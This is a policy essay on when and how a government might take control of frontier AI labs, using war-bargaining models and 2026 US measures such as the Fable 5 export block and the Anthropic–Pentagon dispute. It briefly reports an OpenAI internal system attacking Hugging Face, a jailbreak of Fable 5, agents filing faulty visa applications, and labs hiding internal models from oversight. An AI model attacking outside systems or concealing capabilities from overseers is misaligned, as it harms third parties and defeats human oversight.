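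If the argument is wrong only in claiming that Washington must either make a lab obey or destroy it, a substantial claim remains. Governments will seek more control over AI models as the models grow more powerful, and a lab that plans to keep final control for itself is planning badly. Ball accepts at least the need for oversight, and Patel grants that some regulation may be inevitable, although he fears how a government would use it. Both can still reject the forced choice, because a regulator can limit what a company does with its models without destroying the company.

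## When a government would act, and why early

Regulation restrains a company only while the state can enforce it. If officials expect a lab to become too powerful to regulate, they have a reason to act while they still can, even if the lab has broken no law and intends no harm. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A bargain that would suit both sides fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep it later.

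### Why a rising power's promises fail

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders go to war when both sides lose something by fighting and there should always be a settlement they would both prefer. He finds two explanations convincing. One side may hide its strength or determination in the hope of better terms, or both sides may understand the situation perfectly but have no way to make a settlement last.

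Fearon explains preventive war by the lack of a lasting settlement. Suppose that a rising state would win a war with probability p₁ today and with a higher probability, p₂, from tomorrow on. Tomorrow it will demand more, and its weaker rival will have to accept. Even if the rising state concedes everything today, that may not make up for what the rival will lose afterwards. In Fearon's model the declining state does better to attack at once when

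δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight both sides give the next period relative to the present one. If they value the future almost as much as the present, the right-hand side is close to zero, and even a small shift in power can make an attack worthwhile.

This can happen even if neither side distrusts the other's motives. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, though it may not expect an attack. Fearon's main example is July 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise was not worth making because a stronger Russia would have had good reason to break it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it alone caused the First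 World War.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that several kinds of conflict share one mechanism: bargaining breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than fighting would destroy. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. The two sides can keep adjusting their terms when power changes gradually, but a sudden jump may leave no offer that the declining side should accept.

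The states in Fearon's argument have no court above them to enforce their promises. But Powell also applies the mechanism within states, to coups and civil wars, and he counts a weak rule of law and "the inability of one Congress to bind another" among the reasons promises fail. Since a court can enforce a lab's promises today, the problem would arise only if officials doubted that it could still do so later.

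Neither Fearon nor Powell wrote about AI companies, so applying their reasoning to a government and a lab is only an illustration. Writers on AI have mostly applied such arguments to rival countries. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

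### A two-period example

Suppose control over a lab's models is worth 1 to the government in each of two periods. The government can try to take control against the lab's resistance. A clash lowers the government's payoff by 0.2, and the winner keeps control from then on. The government would win with probability 0.9 now but only 0.3 later.

Acting now is worth 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6. If the government waits, the lab can give it at most full control in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, the lab only has to offer what the government could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Waiting is worth at most 1.1, so the government acts now.

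This holds even if the lab is not greedy. If a later clash would also reduce the lab's payoff by 0.2, the lab could expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 from fighting, and would have no reason to honour a promise that left it with less. The government could then hope for 0.5 in the second period and 1.5 in all, still less than 1.6.

| Situation | Acting now | Waiting, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later chance of winning is 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | Government acts |
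| Later chance of winning is 0.85 | 1.6 | 1.65 | Bargain possible |
| Later chance is 0.3, but a guarantee is worth 0.7 in the second period | 1.6 | 1.7 | Bargain possible |
| Later chance is 0.3, but acting now costs 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Bargain possible |

With these numbers, the government can wait if its later chance stays above 0.8. If it expects a lower chance, waiting makes sense only if it has a binding guarantee worth more than 0.6 in the second period or if its own losses from acting now would exceed 0.7. The calculation leaves out the losses of the lab and the public, and any value in respecting property rights, so it addresses only what a government would do, not what it ought to do.

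### Guarantees and costs

A guarantee is anything that preserves the government's control later, whatever the lab wants by then. Inspectors inside the lab are an example, but their reports of a dangerous training run would be worth little unless officials could still stop it. Voluntary commitments are weaker still. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), labs write these commitments themselves, choose the tests and judge whether they have passed, while outsiders learn only what the labs disclose.

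Fearon mentions another remedy, in which the rising side hands over some of the sources of its strength, as European powers did when they let rivals make compensating territorial gains. Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations?* proposes requiring AI companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, with a third party checking compliance. This would have a similar effect, although the article does not refer to Fearon. A government could buy the same capabilities that the lab's own staff use, so its chance of winning later would fall less.

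Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance* (2026) reaches a related conclusion without mathematics. Its author trusts companies with strong AI more than governments, but expects a government that feels it has no say to "lunge and take over the whole thing". The post therefore recommends lasting ways for officials to interfere, so that they have some control and feel that they do. In the example, that feeling would keep the peace only as long as officials believed their control would last.

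Guarantees also cost money to maintain. Powell describes a separate motive for war, which arises when deterring an opponent forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might force the United States to consider starting a war. Permanent inspection of a lab would be far cheaper, but the same comparison applies. A guarantee worth 0.7 makes waiting worth 1.7, so the government would again prefer to act if supervision cost more than 0.1 in total.

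If agencies and banks run on the lab's models, a clash with the lab could interrupt their work, which adds to the government's cost of acting. In *Locked Down*, an essay on AI and national security, Leicht argues that the US government must keep the leading labs afloat or lose its strategic edge and a stock market rally. Even so, a cost of 0.7 is high, because it is more than a third of everything at stake in the example.

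A government's dependence on a lab can also bring a clash forward. An army that relies on the lab's models will find it harder to move against the lab, so the government's chance of winning falls as dependence grows. Officials who see this coming therefore have a reason to act early. A lab that wants to be safe from seizure would have to become indispensable before officials realised what was happening.

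### Mines, data centres and researchers

Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, described bargaining power moving in the opposite direction, from companies to governments. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) he introduced the obsolescing bargain, a pattern he found in mining and oil. Before a foreign company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the host country offers generous terms. Once the company has dug a mine, it cannot move it. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) says that the company's assets then become hostages and power passes to the host government.

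In Vernon's account, a government gains by waiting because the company keeps adding to what the government could seize. Vernon mainly had foreign companies in mind, whereas American labs face their own government. But Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, finds a domestic version of the argument in Vernon's last book, where rich countries also begin to ask the multinationals in their midst, "What have you done for me lately?"

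The evidence for Vernon's model varies by industry. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* examines 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. It accepts that the bargain tends to shift towards the host in extractive industries, but finds no such inherent shift in manufacturing. Andersson, in a study of nationalisation, notes that governments almost stopped seizing foreign subsidiaries within about five years of the mid-1970s, which seems to contradict the model. Governments may have found they could use their stronger position to raise taxes instead, so the decline in seizures does not prove that they had lost bargaining power.

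Like a mine, a data centre cannot be moved, and its owner needs the government's permission to keep it connected to the grid. As labs spend more on data centres, they give the government more to threaten. But the chips inside lose their value much faster than a mineral deposit, and a lab has to keep finding money to replace them, which makes its bargain with the government more like a manufacturer's.

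The lab probably gains bargaining power over models and staff as long as the models keep improving. Officials could seize a model's files, but they could not make the lab's researchers work well on the next one. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard notes that the lead passes between a few companies within weeks or even days. A seized model could therefore soon fall behind unless its new owners kept improving it.

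Powell's version of the model suits this risk because it expresses the losses from fighting as a share of future value. If both sides care greatly about the future and fighting destroys 20% of that value, a government should act only if it expects its chance of winning to drop by more than 25 percentage points. If a takeover drove away enough researchers to destroy half the value, no expected drop would justify it.

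How soon a government needs to act also depends on what it wants. Its chance of stopping a lab may stay high even if its chance of successfully running one falls because the work becomes harder for outsiders to understand. A government that only wants to be able to stop development therefore has less reason to hurry than one that wants to direct it. Leicht is more confident about the state's position. He argues that a government which controls chips and software can use advanced AI to monitor everyone else's. If he is right, the later chance in the example is closer to 0.85 than to 0.3.

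### Whether officials would see the shift coming

The discussion so far has assumed that the government knows how its chances will change. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, questions that assumption in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a March 2025 forum post. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Herd had met researchers who were certain that governments would not intervene in time to matter, and others who were equally certain that they would.

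Herd expects elected politicians to be slow to recognise the importance of AGI, but thinks national security staff will notice earlier because they pay close attention to the balance of power between countries. He imagines them starting informally, with a couple of officials visiting each leading lab, asking to follow its progress and mentioning that nobody wants to involve Congress or the president. Such monitoring needs no new law, and officials could expand it as their concern grew. Herd thinks a lab could escape such a government only if AI advanced extremely quickly, since its leaders and staff would remain within reach of the law.

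Herd says he is not an expert in government or law, and he relied partly on chatbots for his legal points, so his confidence in existing powers needs checking. The June 2026 export control directive fits his expectation that officials would notice, but it does not show that they were thinking about a future loss of power. Leicht attributes such decisions to narrow security worries, and says small banks' fears about cyberattacks drew in the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Officials may therefore act early for reasons that have little to do with the commitment problem.

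They may also see the shift and do nothing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a plausible scenario in which the US government understands the risks and helps labs protect their models from theft, but leaves chief executives or boards in control. One reason could be that politicians care less about what happens after they leave office. In the two-period example, a government that valued the second period at less than 37.5% of the first would prefer to wait, even if its later chance were 0.3.

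Uncertainty has the opposite effect on a government that does care about the future. If its later chance will be 0.85, acting now leaves it only 0.05 worse off than the best bargain would. If the chance will be 0.3, waiting leaves it at least 0.5 worse off. With these numbers, acting is the better choice if the probability that the lower figure is right is more than one in eleven. A government could therefore act against a lab that was never going to threaten it.

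To avoid both mistakes, Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments gather information, protect whistleblowers and build the capacity to test models now, while leaving most rules for later. These measures would help officials judge how fast their position is changing and would preserve some of their ability to act later. The approach works only if governments start early, because institutions take a long time to build.

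### Models that stay inside the lab

Officials could also underestimate a lab whose best model is not on sale. Planned Obsolescence considers a company that uses such a model to speed up its own research and keeps it from everyone else, including the government. The company might develop advanced weapons before anyone outside knew what the model could do. Testing shortly before release would not reveal this in time, since the company could already have used the model internally for months.

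This is Fearon's other explanation for war, in which one side has information that it cannot safely share. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because Russia would not have believed announcements alone, and a detailed explanation would have revealed Japan's plans. A lab with a powerful secret model would face a similar difficulty, because proving how strong the model was might provoke the seizure the lab wanted to avoid.

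Secrecy has already failed in one case, but only after harm had occurred. The OpenAI system that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was, by Leicht's account, the company's leading internal system. After that summer's incidents, LawAI (2026), a legal research organisation, called for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into how labs use their AI systems internally. Outside auditors could provide some of this visibility. In the model, they would help a government tell which labs are about to outgrow its control, so that it need not act against those that are not.

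### Several labs at once

The competition among labs that Patel emphasises would change the numbers in the example. The government would lose less by acting against any one lab, but it would also keep a high chance of winning later, because no single lab would be pulling away from the state. Officials would then have less reason to act early.

How long this protection lasts depends on the pace of research. Planned Obsolescence puts the leading companies within a few months of one another, but warns that a few months could mean a very large capability gap if AI begins to do most AI research. The government would then face the sudden jump in power that Powell identifies as dangerous. Deliberately keeping several labs equally capable would be difficult, and the post adds that a tighter race would leave them less time to make their systems safe.

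A guarantee is also harder to arrange when there are several labs. A company that accepts inspectors and slows down for them may lose ground to one that does not, and its promise does not bind its competitors. A government worried about the whole industry therefore has more reason to impose the same conditions on every leading lab than to seize one and leave the others free to carry on.

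## The forms of government control, from voluntary terms to ownership

A government that wants to set conditions for every leading lab has options ranging from asking the labs to sign voluntary terms to buying them. The table lists six forms of control, ordered by how much freedom each takes from a lab. The order is approximate, because a small shareholding without votes would leave a lab freer than an official's power to block its releases.

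| Form | What passes to the government | US legal authority | Use up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary terms | Early access, for as long as the lab agrees | None needed | June order, September Accord |
| Mandatory testing and reporting | A small part of the direction of development | State laws; no general federal statute | A federal reporting rule, later revoked; several state laws |
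| Power to block a release | Access | Export control law, though lawyers dispute this | One order, covering two Anthropic models |
| Compulsory supply | Use, and some access | Defense Production Act | A threat against Anthropic |
| Public shareholding | Part of ownership | A deal with the company, or a new law | Intel and U.S. Steel; proposals for AI companies |
| Takeover | All four kinds of control | A new law, with compensation | None |

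### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had been expected to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed it after inviting leading AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

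Lawyers at Alston & Bird point out that the order expressly disclaims authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. Formally, then, a lab can choose whether to share access for a month, and it still decides what to release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on two models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its title from the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of safeguards. Each company promises controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee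 of its board to receive the reports.

The auditor's findings therefore go to the lab's own directors, and none of the four layers gives an official the right to see them or to stop a release. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Existing law may partly make up for this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and it could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception.

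The Accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and set standards, which could expose them to antitrust liability. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A law that imposed the same standards on everyone would reduce that risk, but the Accord says such a law may make sense only "over time".

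### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the FTC and the federal personnel office. It answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

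At its first meeting in mid-October the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models themselves (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now also develops Musk's AI models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines that the White House announced afterwards:

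- By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put their internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditors will start work up to a month before the companies have to settle the minimum standards for the controls being audited, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The deadlines still make failure easier to see, since anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor.

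### Mandatory testing and reporting

A lab can withdraw from a voluntary pledge but not from a legal duty to report. Under that duty, the lab still decides what to build and when to release it.

The federal government has once required developers of very large models to report their training runs and safety tests. President Biden imposed the requirement by an order in October 2023, using the information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act, and Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. States have since gone further than the federal government. Several require transparency plans and reports of serious incidents, and Illinois also requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. California passed laws in October 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors.

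The administration may be returning to federal reporting. Clayton told an interviewer on 17 October that the public wants to know "the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory incident reports, and that Clayton cited as an example 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had filed through a State Department website during testing. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims independently, and says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that officials will not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves.

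Only Congress can make such duties general and lasting. In October it was considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes internal risk management and independent outside evaluation. The Congress elected in November 2026 could not act before the Force's meeting with the companies, because it was due to take office a month later, on 3 January 2027. Any bill that the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

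### Blocking a release: Fable 5 in June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on defence. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

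Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this during a call with White House officials about an unrelated matter. Fortune (2026) reports that they encouraged him to take it to Bessent, the treasury secretary, and that he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

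At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

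The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes him describing the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling the flaw had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The White House may also have acted because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report that was based on one unnamed source and relayed by Tom's Hardware.

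Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. It mentioned no earlier request to withdraw the model. The company argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt all new releases.

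Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It said that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had omitted this detail, which lends some weight to Sacks's account. But Anthropic then tried the same task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is correct, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this capability from attackers. Anthropic ran the tests itself, though outsiders can repeat them on the models it names. The government has published no comparable evidence.

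### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which let officials tell a single company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductors for China. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce's action was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

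The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the framework is at least plausible on its face. It fits a model's weights best, but ordinary users never receive those. Officials could also argue that some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. Typing a question into a model on an American server much less clearly involves an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

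Commerce's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, weakened the government's case in some respects. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Under earlier rules, Commerce had not counted "theoretical or potential access" as a release, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

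Commerce's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. The essay's counterargument is that the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the machine-readable version of an ordinary program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. The company Legion Legaltech made a similar argument about access when it sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the question remains open for the next model.

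### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" in the United States (Fortune (2026)). On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Commerce removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

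The settlement covered more than this one flaw. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The company promised officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. The government thus restored access in return for some influence over development, which the June order had only invited labs to share. Anthropic says these promises build partly on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of them resulted from the directive.

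The directive also affected OpenAI, which had not received one. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and offered it first to a small group of customers that officials had approved. Sam Altman accepted the testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but the request carried more weight because the company had just seen Commerce take a competitor's product offline within hours.

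Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The dispute is therefore mainly about who decides, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. Export control law was not written to settle these questions for AI models.

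### Compulsory supply under the Defense Production Act

Unlike a block on releasing a model, the Defense Production Act can make a company supply what the government needs. Title I lets the president require companies to put defence orders first and direct how they allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the person responsible can go to prison for up to a year. Other parts of the Act let the government finance production, demand information from companies and review foreign takeovers.

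The Pentagon routinely gives its orders priority under the Defense Production Act, and in 2020 Trump used the Act to make General Motors build ventilators. For a frontier lab, the simplest use would be an order for computing power or for a model the lab already sells. The lab would keep its ownership but would have to fill the government's order before those of other customers.

It is less clear whether a court would let the government use the Act to force a lab to drop its rules on use or to train a version without safeguards. Under Commerce's regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply what was ordered. A lab could argue that its usage policy is such a term and that it does not sell a model without safeguards. The government could reply that a contractor cannot use its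 standard terms to defeat a law written for emergencies.

The Pentagon threatened to use the Act during its dispute with Anthropic. On 19 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' summary of a Reuters report, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat but declined to rule out using the Act against it. Such a power helps the government in negotiations even when it is not used, because a lab cannot be sure how a court would limit it.

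### Shares in AI companies

A government that takes shares in a company becomes an owner, but how much control it gains depends on the rights attached to the shares. The two recent American precedents differ sharply in those rights.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by taking shares in exchange for grants that Congress had already approved. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most questions, so its stake gives it little say in what Intel builds.

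The government did the opposite with U.S. Steel. As a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company in June 2025, it took a single "golden share", which has almost no financial value but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or transferring production abroad. A golden share in an AI lab could let officials veto the release of a new model or the sale of its weights, and would give them more control over development than a large block of ordinary shares.

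Neither deal would be easy to repeat with a frontier lab. Intel was waiting for public money, and the government could have stopped the sale of U.S. Steel using its Defense Production Act authority to review foreign takeovers. A lab funded by private American investors needs neither a grant nor that approval. The government would have to offer something else, such as electricity, land or large contracts, unless Congress passed a law.

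Trump spoke in June 2026 about public stakes in AI companies, and one reported proposal was for a 5% stake in OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax that the companies would pay in shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round. At that price, 5% would be worth about $48 billion and half the company more than $480 billion. A 5% stake would share some of the profits with the public but give the government little say. Half the shares, if they carried votes, could give it a decisive say in choosing the directors and, through them, in what the lab builds.

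A stake would also give the government a financial interest in the companies it is supposed to restrain. If the government had owned part of Anthropic in June, switching off the company's newest product would have cost the Treasury money. That might have made officials more careful about the evidence, but it might also make them reluctant to act against a model that really was dangerous.

### Takeover

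A full takeover would move all four kinds of control to the government at once. No current statute clearly authorises one. The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority. Congress could pass a new law authorising a takeover, and the Constitution would then require fair compensation. Compensation for Anthropic alone, at its latest valuation, would roughly equal a year of US defence spending.

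### Two forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a large government role in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected Washington to take AI more seriously as models improved, and some form of government-led project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. The core researchers would move to a secure site, and the national security state would take charge of building superintelligence. He argued that only the state could protect the models from Chinese spies and provide a trustworthy chain of command over such a weapon. He did not insist on formal nationalisation, and thought the labs and cloud companies might remain private and work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

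*Soft Nationalization* (2024), a paper from the AI policy group Convergence Analysis, disagreed. It argued that Washington could meet its security goals at much lower cost by leaving the labs in private hands and combining narrower tools, such as security rules, oversight and contract conditions. Soft nationalisation in this sense means growing government direction of a private lab without full ownership.

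The record so far fits soft nationalisation better than Aschenbrenner's forecast. In 2026 the government used an export rule, a voluntary testing scheme and a signed pledge, but left research and ownership with the companies. No lab's core researchers are known to have moved to a government site. But the dates he gave have not yet passed, and the looser version of his forecast, in which companies work as contractors, overlaps with the stronger forms of soft nationalisation. The clearest sign that he was right would be officials directing what the leading labs train next, with the labs' best researchers working behind military security.

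Soft nationalisation is also an easier forecast to satisfy, since almost any measure short of a takeover counts in its favour. Its more specific prediction, that control will keep growing, has a mixed record. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule, and the Fable directive lasted 18 days. Crowell & Moring consider the September Accord a step towards lighter regulation than the June order. Federal control has so far come in bursts, followed by negotiation and partial retreat, though each round has left officials with a little more access to the labs.

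### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, thinks even this much control is a mistake. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues that bans and pauses are futile because countries will not give up a technology their adversaries are developing. He would rather deal with harmful uses through existing laws, technical standards and continuing cooperation between developers and governments. He and Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, have also argued that licensing would slow useful products and protect large companies, since smaller competitors cannot afford long approval procedures.

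Some members of the administration share parts of this view. Kupor says there is "no magical kill switch" that would make adversaries slow down too. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety worries to obtain rules that work as an anti-competitive "moat".

The Fable directive is a good example for Thierer's side. One company's warning about another company's product led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day. The letter that caused it gave no specific reasons, and other models on sale apparently had the same capability. The R Street Institute also objects that software, unlike a numbered shipment, has no physical chokepoint where inspectors can enforce export controls. This objection applies more to models whose weights anyone can download than to Fable, which Anthropic could switch off in an evening.

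One weakness of existing law is that most of it applies after the harm. A court can make a lab pay for a break-in, but if a model helped someone disable a power grid, no lab could fully compensate the victims. Thierer's objections are strong against state ownership or a slow licensing agency, but weaker against a duty to report serious incidents, which delays no product and costs a small company little. In June the government intervened even though it had no licensing law for AI and had disclaimed any such power ten days earlier. Opposing new legislation may therefore leave labs exposed to improvised orders under old statutes, with fewer safeguards than a law written for the purpose could give them.

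## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In March 2026, three months before the Fable directive, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from defence work after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon improvised with two old laws on the security of government supply chains. Anthropic challenged its exclusion under both laws. A judge in San Francisco struck down one decision on 27 August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September.

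Judge Rita Lin decided the San Francisco case, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of the dispute. She ruled without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the facts that mattered.

### The contract and the new clause

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

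Officials did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to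 another supplier.

Other companies faced the same demand. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Up to this point the dispute looks like ordinary procurement, with a large buyer setting standard terms and one seller objecting.

### Two threats and a deadline

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He objected that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He did not suggest that the models were unsafe or open to tampering.

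He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions.

Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. They make more sense as bargaining, because either would have taken away the company's power to refuse, and Hegseth could want that without having decided whether the product was dangerous.

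Amodei responded publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

### The orders of 27 February and the designations of 3 March

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

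A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also forbade every contractor, supplier or partner of the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. The government later conceded in court that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose this ban.

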